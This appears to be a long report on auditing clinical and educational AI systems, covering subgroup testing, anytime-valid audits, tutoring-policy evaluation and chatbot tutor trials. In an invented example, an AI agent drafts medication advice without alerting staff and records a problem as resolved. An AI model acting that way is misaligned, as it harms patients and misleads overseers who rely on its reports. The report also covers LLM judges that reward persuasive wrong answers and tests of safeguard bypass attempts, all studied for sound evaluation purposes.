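*Hidden stratification* occurs when a system's good average performance hides a group of cases on which it performs badly. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for images with a chest drain and 0.77 for images without one. A drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model had partly learned to recognize patients whom doctors had already treated, and it did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis.

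*Subgroup testing* measures performance separately in groups that the auditors choose beforehand. Some groupings, such as age and sex, are already in the records. Others depend on the task, and an expert may have to label the images first. In the hip audit, a radiologist labelled fractures by location and displacement (how far the broken pieces had moved apart). The detector scored below the radiologists only for subtle fractures (0.964 against 0.982), of which there were just nine.

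In *exploratory error analysis*, auditors look for something the errors have in common. A radiologist reviewed all ten of the detector's errors and noticed several abnormal bones. The team then searched the 400 images for Paget's disease, which distorts bone, and for severe deformities of the hip joint. They found six cases, and the detector was wrong on three of them, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall.

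The detector also missed a fracture with obvious displacement. The subgroup tests had not revealed this problem, because the AUROC was 1.000 for both moderate and severe displacement. A fracture can score higher than almost every healthy hip and still fall below the threshold, so subgroup tests should also report errors at the threshold the hospital will use. Heat maps of the image areas that influenced the network suggest that it missed the fracture because it relied mainly on the inner edge of the bone, where displaced pieces can happen to form an unbroken curve. The researchers acknowledge that one error is too little evidence to confirm this.

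Ten errors is also a small sample to learn from. The 400 images came from a validation set of 4,577. At the detector's reported error rates and the usual frequency of fractures, the full set would contain about 70 errors. Reviewing them all would have taken little work and might have revealed more patterns.

Liu and colleagues use *adversarial testing* in medicine to mean deliberately changing an input to see how the output changes, which is broader than the usual meaning of imitating an attacker. They cite a study in which the position of a patient's shoulders and the left and right markers misled a COVID-19 detector. Hip fracture detectors need similar tests. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) reported in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* that a network used facts about patients and their care that merely tend to accompany fractures.

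Clinical trials of AI systems should now include some of this work. According to Liu and colleagues, CONSORT-AI, the guideline for reports of such trials, and SPIRIT-AI, its counterpart for trial protocols, include error analysis in their minimum reporting requirements. Neither guideline sets a limit on the errors themselves.

### The danger of searching after seeing the results

The radiologist noticed the abnormality by looking at the ten errors. Any ten X-rays share many features by coincidence, and a careful search will find some of them. The probability of three or more of the errors falling among the six abnormal bones by chance is about 1 in 5,000, but this greatly overstates the evidence because the auditors hadn't picked out those bones before the test.

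Choosing groups beforehand reduces this problem but does not remove it. The hip audit reported results for 15 subgroups. Fifteen independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would have had a 54% chance of producing at least one. The auditors ran no significance tests and presented the findings as leads to follow up. Small groups can also make a system look safer than it is. Even with no errors in six cases, the true error rate could be as high as 39%.

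The remedy is to test the suspected group again on new cases. Twenty more abnormal bones would probably be enough here. If the true error rate were 2.5%, there would be only about a 1% chance of three or more errors among the 20. If it were 50%, three or more would be almost certain.

Auditors often want to follow a lead immediately, checking a few cases, looking for similar ones and stopping once they are convinced. With an ordinary significance test, someone who checks the result after every case and keeps going will eventually declare a failure even if none exists. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, replace that test with a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and, before seeing each answer, bets that the system performs badly in a chosen group. In the simplest version, the stake after *t* cases is

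*E*ₜ = ∏ₖ *p*(*Y*ₖ; *q* − δ) / *p*(*Y*ₖ; *q*).

Here *Y*ₖ records whether answer *k* was right, *q* is the required success rate, and the auditor bets that the actual rate is lower by δ. Suppose the system must be right 90% of the time and the auditor bets that it is right only 70% of the time. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If every group meets the requirement, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore switch groups or stop at any time, provided each bet comes before the answer.

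Three wrong answers in a row would raise the stake to 27, enough to show a systematic failure. The hip detector's three errors and three correct answers would raise it to only 12.7, one error short of enough, even if the auditor had bet on abnormal bones in advance.

Passing an audit is harder to interpret than failing one. Zhou and colleagues test a second hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will find a failing group. They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this hypothesis before the auditor has used up an agreed number of cases. Rejecting it shows only that this strategy did not find a failure. In their simulations, auditors who sampled evenly from known groups often passed systems that had a failing group. A standard could guard against this by requiring auditors to show first that they can find a planted failure.

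The method worked well on a language-model program that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The program agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor learned to focus on the weak categories without being given the categories. In some experiments, the method needed as few as 20 cases. But the experiments counted only groups that made up at least 5% of cases. The six abnormal bones were 1.5% of the hip images, so an audit for rare, serious failures would need a lower minimum and more cases.

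### A fixed set of tests

*RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of pre-deployment tests with limits that developers can fix in advance. Each main measure gets a 95% confidence interval. The system passes if the whole interval is within the limit and fails if the whole interval is outside it; otherwise the result is "inconclusive". With this third verdict, a system can't pass merely because the test set is too small to reveal a problem.

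The name stands for reliability, inclusivity, sensitivity, equity and deployability. The reliability test counts how many decisions flip after small changes to the input, such as measurement noise. The inclusivity test compares the demographic groups with the highest and lowest AUROC, and the sensitivity test counts how many decisions flip when a hospital moves the alert threshold. The equity test compares scores with patients' need for care, but it can't block deployment because the result depends heavily on how need is measured. Deployability covers speed and the consistency of explanations. The table shows the first three measures for five of the seven datasets.

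| Dataset | AUROC | Flipped by input changes (limit 5%) | AUROC gap between groups (limit 0.05) | Flipped by moving the threshold (limit 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients | 0.961 | 6.4%, fail | 0.059, inconclusive | 19.9%, fail |
| Diabetes patients at 130 US hospitals | 0.636 | 0.04%, pass | 0.262, fail | 49.1%, fail |
| 2024 US health survey, heart disease | 0.836 | 1.1%, pass | 0.328, fail | 22.5%, fail |
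| 2023 US health survey, diabetes | 0.839 | 1.7%, pass | 0.183, fail | 32.5%, fail |
| 2021–2023 US examination survey, diabetes | 0.964 | 2.7%, pass | 0.075, inconclusive | 9.8%, inconclusive |

The group gaps are the most important finding, since the two models with an AUROC of about 0.84 look acceptable on average. The largest gap is exaggerated because it includes a group with about 14 test patients, even though the framework's rule excludes groups smaller than 30. Without such groups, the gap is 0.221, which still fails.

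The threshold test is less convincing. It starts at 0.5 and tries every setting from 0.1 to 0.9, so anyone with a predicted risk between 10% and 50% changes category. A model that correctly gives many patients a 30% risk would fail this test. On the synthetic patients, moving the threshold by five percentage points changed only about 2% of decisions, which is closer to what a hospital would notice.

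Bellibatlu and colleagues trained all these models themselves, so the results don't show how often products in use would fail. The tests also cover only groups that someone has named, so they would have found the problem with abnormal bones only if the developer had thought to label such bones.

### Auditing whole trajectories

For a dosing system or a tutor, one case is a whole sequence of actions. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating AI agents, which plan and act over many steps. Of these, 105 dealt mainly with behaviour, such as task success, and only 14 with whether evidence remains valid over time.

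They use an invented example to show why testing the parts separately is not enough. An agent that supports patients after surgery retrieves a kidney test result that is 105 minutes old, although the hospital's limit is 60. It classifies a new symptom as routine, but classifies it differently when the patient rewords it. It then drafts advice to change the medication without alerting staff, records the problem as resolved and gives the follow-up a low priority, so the next shift misses it. The retrieval tool, the classifier and the text generator could each pass their own tests. The dangerous step is drafting the advice without alerting staff, but a check on the age of the test result would have stopped the agent two steps earlier.

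An audit of failed trajectories should therefore look for the first harmful departure, the earliest decision that was unacceptable and contributed to the harm. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the original error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. If a patient on the vasopressor system has a stroke at hour 20, the last dose may have been a reasonable response to a mistake at hour 6. In a simulator, auditors can go back to hour 6, substitute an acceptable dose and see whether the harm still occurs. With real patients, they must rely on expert judgement, and experts who know how the case ended tend to see too many mistakes. Mixing in successful trajectories and hiding the outcomes would reduce this bias.

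The other audit methods carry over with some changes. Subgroups can include kinds of trajectory, such as pupils who fail three exercises in a row. The statistics should count patients or pupils, since 50 doses for one patient are not 50 independent tests. Mirto and colleagues make a similar point with an invented case in which two of 25 recommendations are unsafe. The usual interval for the unsafe rate, 2% to 25%, is too narrow if the recommendations influence one another. Mirto and colleagues also separate estimating a rate from deciding whether to block an action. Software should immediately block an action that breaks a strict safety rule, however low the overall unsafe rate.

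### Failures with no broken part

FMEA starts with a part or step that fails, so it can overlook accidents in which every part works as designed. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with the losses the team wants to prevent, such as a death. The team diagrams who or what controls each process and what information comes back to the controller. The team then asks how each control action could be unsafe and what could cause that.

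| How an action can be unsafe | Vasopressor system | Mathematics tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | Gives no drug while blood pressure is dangerously low | Does not tell the teacher that a pupil is stuck |
| Taken when harmful | Raises the dose because of a false low reading | Sets advanced exercises for a pupil who lacks the basics |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | Raises the dose again before the last increase has taken effect | Tests a skill before teaching it |
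| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Stops the drug abruptly once pressure recovers | Keeps setting easy exercises after the pupil has mastered them |

The four hazard scenarios for the AI Clinician belong to the first two rows. The last two rows require a sequence of decisions.

The cause is often a controller's incorrect model of the process. When an insulin tube is blocked, for example, the dosing algorithm may count insulin that never reached the body. Interactions between controllers can be just as dangerous. Suppose one program sets the vasopressor dose and another sets fluids, and both respond to the same drop in blood pressure. Each dose would be right if the other program did nothing, but the two doses together push the pressure too high. Both programs then cut back, and the pressure falls again.

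STPA provides a list of conditions to test. For the two programs, auditors could run both on the same simulated patient, delay one program's blood pressure readings by 15 minutes and have a simulated nurse change a dose by hand. STPA does not estimate how likely an accident is, and a team can still leave a controller out of its diagram.

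## Learned tutoring policies: predicted gains and classroom experiments

The mathematics tutor in the earlier examples is invented, but researchers have been trying to build tutors that learn what to teach next since the 1960s. Schools can test such a policy far more safely than hospitals can test a learned drug dose, because a badly chosen exercise usually wastes only a few minutes of a pupil's time. Several teams have therefore compared their predictions with real students' results, which has never been done with patients for the AI Clinician.

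### What the tutor has to infer

Gao, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2023), in *HOPE*, describe a tutor that teaches probability to computer science students at a US university. Ten times per student, it chooses whether the student should solve the next problem alone, study a worked solution or solve it with the tutor. The state consists of 142 measurements, such as the time taken per step, the share of correct entries and the number of hints requested. The reward comes only at the end, when a final test shows how much the student has improved since the start.

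None of the 142 measurements is the student's knowledge, which the tutor has to infer from answers. A common method is Bayesian knowledge tracing. Suppose the tutor puts the chance that a pupil can add fractions at 40%. Pupils who have the skill still make a slip 10% of the time, and pupils who lack it guess correctly 20% of the time. After one right answer, the chance that the pupil has the skill is

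0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75.

If each exercise also teaches the skill to 20% of the pupils who lack it, the estimate rises to 0.80. A second right answer raises it to 0.96, and tutors commonly move pupils on at 0.95. But a pupil who has learned nothing will guess both answers correctly 4% of the time. If the assumed rates of slips and guesses are wrong, the tutor moves pupils on too early or too late, and every later exercise depends on that decision.

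### A gain that appeared only in simulation

In *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017) worked with a fractions tutor for pupils aged about nine to eleven. They used records from more than 1,000 pupils, who had received the tutor's activities in a partly random order, to fit models of how pupils learn. They then derived teaching policies and compared five policies in an experiment with over 300 pupils. No policy did significantly better than the others, although an adaptive policy had done better in simulation.

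The simulation used a single student model, which overestimated how well the adaptive policy would perform. It also assumed every pupil would complete 40 problems. In the classroom, pupils on a simple baseline policy completed about 48 on average, while no other group averaged more than 28. The baseline assigned only the type of problem that took the least time, so its pupils got more practice.

Doroudi and colleagues responded with the *robust evaluation matrix*. The developer scores each policy under several plausible student models and prefers a policy only if it does well across them. This guards against choosing a policy that does well only under the student model used to create it.

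A small invented example shows how the matrix works. A tutor has six exercises to teach two skills, equivalent fractions and adding fractions. Each exercise on a skill the pupil lacks has a 50% chance of teaching it, and the tutor can tell whether the pupil has learned it. Two of the policies practise one skill until the pupil has it, then switch to the other and stop when the pupil has both. The third alternates between the skills regardless of the pupil's answers, starting with equivalent fractions. The table gives the average number of skills a pupil has at the end.

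| Policy | Skills are independent | Addition requires equivalence | Pupils forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition first | 1.88 | 0.00 | 1.71 |
| Equivalence first | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| Alternating | 1.75 | 1.56 | 1.57 |

In the last column, the skills are independent, but each exercise on one skill has a 10% chance of making the pupil forget the other. A developer who used only the independent model could not tell the top two policies apart. If pupils can't learn addition before equivalence, the addition-first policy teaches nothing, because the tutor doesn't move on until the pupil succeeds at addition, which never happens. The equivalence-first policy beats alternating under all three models, so it is the one to try in a classroom.

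The matrix can't reveal a mistake that all its models share, as the team discovered when they used it to choose a policy for a new experiment. The policy gave pupils the quickest problems first and skipped any whose skills they had probably mastered. The models predicted that it would raise scores on a 16-point test by 0.31 to 2.23 points, and most predicted at least one point. Among 220 pupils, the average score was 7.97 with the new policy and 8.12 with the baseline. Pupils on the new policy improved slightly more (1.55 points against 1.32), but the difference was not significant. If scores had a standard deviation of three points, the margin of error would be about 0.8 points, so a small gain remains possible but a two-point gain is very unlikely.

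All the models had estimated the time per problem from earlier classes, in which pupils usually reached the quick problems after a lot of practice. The new policy set these problems at the start, and pupils took much longer to solve them. Like the vasopressor policy, it had caused its own distribution shift. The pupils also differed from those in the earlier data. Developers can anticipate this difference, and *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning* tests policies offline on stronger and weaker learners. A matrix for a sequential system should also vary any quantity that the policy can change, such as the time a problem takes.

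### When learned policies have helped

In a 2019 review, the same three researchers found 41 experiments that compared a learned policy with another way of ordering lessons. In 21 of them, a learned policy beat every alternative on at least one measure. Four found a benefit only for lower-performing students, four found that the learned policy beat some alternatives but not all, ten found no significant difference, and one found that the alternative did better. These counts add up to 40, and the review elsewhere gives the total as 36, but 21 is more than half of each total.

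The results depended heavily on what the policy had to decide. For flashcard tasks such as learning foreign words, learned policies performed best in 11 of 14 experiments. Psychologists have good models of how people forget single facts and know that spacing out reviews helps. When policies chose the type of activity, such as a worked example or a problem, four of ten experiments found an overall benefit and another four found a benefit for lower-performing students. When policies ordered topics that build on one another, as most of school mathematics does, none clearly beat all the alternatives.

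Of 24 experiments that found a benefit for at least some students, 17 compared the learned policy only with a random order or with other learned policies that had no record of working well. About a third of the experiments that found no benefit relied on such weak comparisons. In classrooms, only three of 15 experiments found that a learned policy was significantly better overall, and four more found a benefit for lower-performing students. For a school considering such a tutor, these classroom results deserve more weight than the overall tally, which includes many short laboratory sessions on material new to the participants.

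*Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* (2020) reports that a learned policy compared well with two alternatives when learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout were considered together. A policy could do well on this combination by assigning less work without teaching more, so a standard should require a separate result for each outcome.

### A fractions game that kept children playing

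One clear success came from Refraction, a game in which children split laser beams into fractions to power spaceships. Many online players quit early. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes a learned policy meant to keep them playing by choosing the next concept at six points in the game. In a test with 2,000 players, the policy improved a measure of how much players completed by 32% compared with both a random order and one that the game's designers had chosen.

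The team selected the policy with importance sampling, the same kind of calculation that gave doubtful results for the AI Clinician. Conditions were much better here because the earlier players had received concepts at random. The researchers therefore knew the probability of every choice, and no hidden fact about a child could have influenced those choices. The game also had only six decisions, few enough for a useful number of players to match a new policy for at least part of the game.

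Mandel and colleagues also tested each policy on periods left out of its training data. A random split would have put players from a school holiday in both halves, which could hide the fact that a policy worked only during the holiday. Their results also show that a model that predicts more accurately can produce a worse policy. As they increased the number of hidden states in a player model from five to 20, it predicted new players' behaviour increasingly well, but the estimated value of the resulting policy peaked at ten states and then fell sharply. The larger models had become better at predicting things that didn't matter for choosing the next concept.

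The experiment is good evidence that developers can choose a policy from past records when those records come from random choices and the sequence is short. It did not measure whether the children learned more about fractions. A school would still need to test learning, since a game could keep children playing by making the levels easier.

### HOPE: predicting test gains

The probability tutor is harder to evaluate because it makes ten decisions and gets its only reward after the last one. If earlier students had received the three options at random, only one in 59,049 would match a given policy at every step, and there were 1,307 students. HOPE (human-centric off-policy evaluation) is meant to get more information from each student by estimating how much each step contributed to the final result.

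It begins by training a program to assign a credit *r* to each step, so that a student's credits add up to that student's final gain *R*. With *N* students and a discount γ on later steps, the program minimizes

(1/*N*) Σᵢ (*R*ᵢ − Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹*r*ᵢₜ)².

HOPE then looks for critical moments, when the choice of action appears to make a large difference. For those moments, it replaces the student's credit with the average for similar students in similar situations, because a single student's record is a noisy measure of what the student knew. Finally, it applies ordinary importance sampling to the resulting credits.

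Gao and colleagues trained three tutoring policies on six semesters of records, then tested them with students in the seventh semester alongside a policy written by experts. HOPE predicted a learning gain of 0.176 for the best learned policy, and the actual gain was 0.167. For the expert policy, it predicted 0.008, and the actual gain was 0.054. None of nine established methods identified the best policy. Eight selected a policy that they predicted would be significantly better than the expert policy, but it was no better in the classroom. The ninth gave all four policies the same value.

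These results are encouraging, but one semester with four policies is a small test, and a random pick would be right a quarter of the time. The best policy's advantage over the expert one had a *p*-value of 0.04, which would not be significant after a standard correction for comparing three learned policies with the expert. HOPE also overestimated that advantage by about half (0.168 instead of 0.113) because its error for the expert policy was larger. A school deciding whether to replace its current tutor needs to know the difference between the two policies, so a standard should limit the error in that difference.

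Three simplified versions of HOPE made less accurate predictions but picked the same policy. One of them averaged over random students instead of similar ones, so HOPE's search for similar students may not be necessary for choosing between policies.

HOPE also did well on sepsis. In a simple simulator, where the true values are known, it had the lowest average error. On records from 221,700 hospital visits, it ranked five treatment policies more accurately than the other methods did, judged by rates of septic shock. But no one used those policies to treat patients, so only the classroom experiment compares HOPE's predictions with the results of policies that real people followed.

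### A language model as adviser and as judge

Developers can now ask a general language model what to do about a student instead of training a policy. Atkinson (2026) tested this in *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, using the records of 800 students from a public Open University dataset. At four points in the course, each system chose between a tutor call, a reminder, extra material, a lighter workload and no action. Atkinson compared these choices with those of a rule that uses each student's final result to decide what would have been best.

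On day 56, the rule required no action for 70% of students, but GPT-4o, a model from 2024, recommended action for 73%. Even if it had identified every student who needed help, it would have flagged 43% of all students unnecessarily, which is more than 60% of those for whom the rule required no action. A prompt written to correct this made the model recommend too little action.

Atkinson also had a language model grade the systems' answers, as many developers now do. The model ranked the answers by the quality of their prose, so a fluent argument for an unnecessary call scored higher than a plain, correct statement that no action was needed.

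The systems that the judge favoured agreed less with the rule, but no student received any of the advice, so this doesn't mean that students did worse. The rule also relies on hindsight. If, on day 56, a student has a 40% chance of failing, a call may be sensible, yet the rule can count it as a mistake if the student later passes. We also can't tell from the records whether a call would have helped. Atkinson, who works for the company Verificate, found that programs trained to copy the rule matched it much more closely than GPT-4o did, but that would be true of almost any consistent rule.

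The warning about the judge is more useful, because a developer can check it without knowing the best decision for every student. Teachers could pick 100 cases where they agree no action is needed and write two answers for each, one brief and correct, the other persuasive and wrong. If the judge often scores the wrong answer higher, the developer should not use that judge to score teaching decisions. The set should also include cases that clearly need action, or a judge could pass by always picking the shorter answer.

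### What would validate a simulated pupil

A simulated pupil would let developers test a tutor on thousands of trajectories before any child used it. MacLellan, Stowers and Brady (2024), in *Evaluating Alternative Training Interventions Using Personalized Computational Models of Learning*, tune models of learning to individual students and use them to compare versions of a fractions tutor. Newer simulators use language models, which can also produce a pupil's explanations, questions and excuses. Their obvious weakness is that the language model can already add fractions, so it has to imitate a pupil who can't and who learns at a realistic speed.

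Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) try to solve this in *AgentSchool* by storing what each simulated pupil knows and misunderstands separately from the conversation, and updating it as lessons proceed. In trials with five language models, these pupils varied more in what they mastered and misunderstood than pupils in a simpler simulator. Ye and colleagues call the results preliminary. Greater variety doesn't show that real pupils would learn the same things as simulated ones from the same lesson.

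They also distinguish between simulated pupils that sound believable, pupils whose learning follows a realistic process, and simulations that can predict the effects of teaching that doesn't exist yet. A teacher who reads the transcripts can judge only whether the pupils sound believable. A test of a new tutoring policy depends on the predictions, which can be wrong even if every line of dialogue is convincing.

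The most direct way to check those answers is to repeat past experiments in the simulator. Developers would simulate the policies from a classroom trial that wasn't used to build the simulator and record the predicted difference before looking up the result. The trials should include failures such as the fractions tutor, since a simulator that predicts a gain for every new policy would look accurate on a list of successes. Random guessing would pick the better of two policies in five out of five trials only 3% of the time. The simulator should also predict the size of the difference, because in many classroom trials it is close to zero.

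Researchers can run other checks on simulated pupils without a new trial. Simulated pupils should remember words better after spaced reviews, and beginners should benefit more from worked examples than advanced pupils do. They should all spend a realistic amount of time on each problem, including when it comes earlier than usual, and do badly under a deliberately poor policy, such as one that sets only problems they have already mastered.

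Approval should cover only the ages, subject and length of teaching that the checks covered. A simulated pupil that has matched real classes over one week of fractions gives little evidence about the results of teaching algebra for a year.

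## Chatbot tutors: learning trials and product safety standards for schools

Schools began using chatbot tutors before anyone had validated a simulated pupil, so the main evidence comes from trials with real pupils. Policies learned from student data usually choose from a fixed set of exercises or activities. A chatbot tutor, which runs on a large language model, can write any reply, so nobody can list its possible actions in advance. It is still a sequential system, because giving away an answer affects what the pupil does next and may affect what the pupil can do alone weeks later.

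### Taking the tutor away

In autumn 2023 Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment at a large high school in Turkey, which they published in *PNAS* in 2025. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which behaved like ordinary ChatGPT and ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The third used GPT Tutor, which Knowledge at Wharton describes as a similar program with teacher input and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

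KQED reports that during practice, pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more problems correctly than the textbook group, and pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. All three groups then took an exam without a chatbot. The GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group (a relative drop, not 17 percentage points), and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. A developer who looked only at practice scores would have wrongly concluded that both chatbots improved learning.

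The exam is an out-of-distribution test because it measures the pupil without the chatbot, whereas practice scores measure the two together. The FDA lists loss of skill among the hazards of automated drug delivery, but there a person takes over only when the device stops. In school, lessons are usually meant to teach pupils to work without the tool.

Students who study with AI don't always do worse when it is taken away. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students a textbook with no AI tutor, with a tutor they could use only after some independent reading, or with unrestricted access to the tutor. Access to the tutor raised scores on an exam taken without it by 0.23 standard deviations (SD), mainly because of the unrestricted group. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative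 AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools. Those with AI scored 0.27 SD higher on an unaided test, and the gain lasted at least a week, though the quality of their unaided essays changed little.

One possible explanation is that a chatbot's answer replaces the practice a mathematics pupil needs, whereas an explanation adds to what a student gets from reading. The students' ages and the models also differed. Whatever the reason, a rule against direct answers is no substitute for testing students without the chatbot. A removal test should also specify whether the questions are new, what the comparison group does in the meantime, and how long the delay is before the exam, because an exam soon after practice can't show what pupils will remember at the end of the year.

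### Three trials with different results

Three randomized trials published in 2026 tested chatbots in ordinary teaching. *Teaching with Gemini* reports a trial in Sierra Leone by Google and its partner Fab AI. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in Tennessee. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested the University of Maryland's course assistant.

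| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8 at 12 schools | Pupils behind in mathematics at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates at one university |
| Units randomly assigned | 48 classrooms | 53 grades within schools | 30 instructors |
| Tool | Gemini's Guided Learning, which pupils used in pairs in teacher-designed lessons | Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo | Assistant built on GPT-4o, drawing on course materials |
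| Comparison | Ordinary lessons | Ordinary remedial sessions, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Length | Nine weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Use | 69% of pupils reached the requested 12 hours | The median pupil messaged the tutor in 17% of exercise sessions that included a mistake | About 15% of students used it at least once |
| Main effect | +0.26 SD (95% interval 0.03 to 0.49) | +0.06 SD per school year | −0.37 SD in sections of the same course, −0.29 SD in all courses |

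The Sierra Leone trial tested a whole way of teaching, so it can't separate the chatbot's contribution from that of the lesson format. Teachers set the goals and wrote starter prompts, pupils worked in pairs on one device, and the class then discussed what it had learned. A monitor at each school charged the devices and fixed technical problems. Two strengths of the trial are that teachers in both groups had the same training and that an outside organization scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. The lessons helped stronger pupils more. The effect grew by 0.195 standard deviations (SD) for each SD of starting skill, which implies a gain of only about 0.06 SD for a pupil one SD below average.

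In Tennessee, pupils did the exercises but rarely talked to the tutor. Only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD. Oreopoulos and Low cite an estimate that Khan Academy practice without AI raised scores by 0.005 SD an hour on average and by 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. They conclude that the test results can be explained without the AI tutor. The estimated gain of 0.06 SD per school year isn't significant at the usual 5% level, but the estimate from their main analysis, which measures gains per term, is significant.

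In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers 0.14 SD, the implied effect of a full year of participation. This estimate comes from the second year alone and assumes that pupils stop benefiting when they leave the remedial sessions, so it is too high if they keep some of the benefit. It is also the combined effect of the exercises and the tutor.

The Maryland result is the hardest to attribute to the chatbot. If the chatbot harmed only the 15% of students who used it, their grades would have to fall by an average of 2.5 SD to lower the whole group's by 0.37 SD. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the findings therefore lack face validity. Bartanen also points out that only two instructors finished the semester with the assistant in tutor mode, which guides students towards an answer, while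 the others left it giving direct answers.

The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the losses also appeared among students who had access to the assistant but never used it. Access might have changed how instructors taught or how students took part. But instructors usually set the grades and knew whether their sections had the assistant, which could have affected their marking. With only 15 instructors in each group, chance differences in teaching or marking could also matter a lot, and the estimate for all courses was significant only at the 10% level. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that the university has held back the wider release. That is reasonable even if the harm turns out not to be real, since the trial found no benefit.

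Another university trial got the opposite result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that instructors had designed for their own classes and found a learning gain of 0.32 SD (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59), measured mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams.

### Carrying a result to another school system

The three main trials used different products, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement between their results comes from the setting. The trials do show that a school would have to match many of a trial's conditions before relying on its results.

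One difference between the Sierra Leone and Tennessee trials is the comparison group. Qualified teachers are scarce in parts of Sierra Leone, and the control classes there had ordinary lessons. In Tennessee, 14 of the 18 schools used other learning software in at least some control sessions. The same tutor could produce a large gain over the ordinary lessons in Sierra Leone and none over the software in Tennessee. A school that already has good practice software should therefore expect a result closer to Tennessee's, even if it plans to buy Gemini.

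The amount of use may matter even more. In Sierra Leone the teacher built the lesson around the chatbot, while in Tennessee pupils had to decide to ask for help. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring program that pupils used for an average of about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the districts expected two 30-minute sessions. A school can measure use within a few weeks, long before it has exam results. If use is far below the level in the trial, the trial's effect no longer applies.

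A tutor's average effect can also hold in a new setting while its effects on different groups of pupils change, so a school that wants a tutor for pupils who are behind needs results for those pupils. The intervention in the Sierra Leone trial widened the gap between stronger and weaker pupils, and in Maryland the estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university. The Tennessee trial found no clear differences between groups, but it could rule out only large ones.

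### The UK product safety standards

Learning trials provide little evidence of whether a chatbot responds safely to a distressed pupil. The UK Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI products in January 2025 and revised them as product safety standards in January 2026. They cover filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, intellectual property, testing and governance. The 2026 version added cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The department does not license products against the standards. The supplier that deals directly with a school is responsible for showing that its product meets them, even if another company built the underlying model.

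The standards describe what a product should do but set no error rates, conversation lengths or numbers of test users. The table lists the duties most relevant to a tutor, in paraphrase, with a suggested test for each.

| Duty | What a test could measure | Length of conversation | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block harmful content throughout a conversation | Share of planted requests that get through | One message, and the longest conversations seen in use | Supplier, with an independent repeat |
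| Resist attempts to bypass the safeguards | Share of known and new attacks that succeed | Many turns, because an attacker can build up gradually | Outside testers |
| Alert staff to possible safeguarding disclosures | Share of scripted disclosures that reach the right person, and false alerts | One message, and hints spread over several days | Supplier for detection, school for the response |
| Recognize distress and direct the pupil to human help | Agreement with specialists on scripted cases | Signs that emerge gradually over many turns | Child mental health specialists |
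| Support thinking instead of replacing it | How often the tutor gives full answers too early, and scores without the tutor | One exercise for the first, weeks or months for the second | Supplier for the first, researchers and schools for the second |
| Avoid encouraging emotional dependence | Replies that present the software as a friend, and changes in pupils' habits | One conversation for the first, months for the second | Researchers independent of the supplier |
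| Avoid flattery and pressure to keep using it | Replies when a pupil insists on a wrong answer or tries to leave | Repeated attempts in one conversation | Supplier, with an independent repeat |
| Test new versions before release | Whether the supplier repeated the whole set of tests | All the lengths above | Supplier, with records that buyers can inspect |

Filtering is the easiest duty to turn into a numerical requirement, because the standards already say that it must work throughout a conversation. In Sierra Leone, conversations between pupils and Gemini averaged 15 messages, or about eight replies from Gemini. If 0.1% of replies were unsafe and errors were independent, 0.8% of conversations with eight replies would contain at least one unsafe reply, as would 9.5% of those with 100 replies. Errors may also become more common as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025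 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A test should therefore place the same harmful request at the beginning, middle and end of a conversation and report each result separately.

Some pupils in Sierra Leone continued the same chat over several days. The researchers split these chats into separate conversations at each 20-minute gap, which is convenient for counting. But a safety test that starts a new chat after each gap would miss problems caused by messages from the day before.

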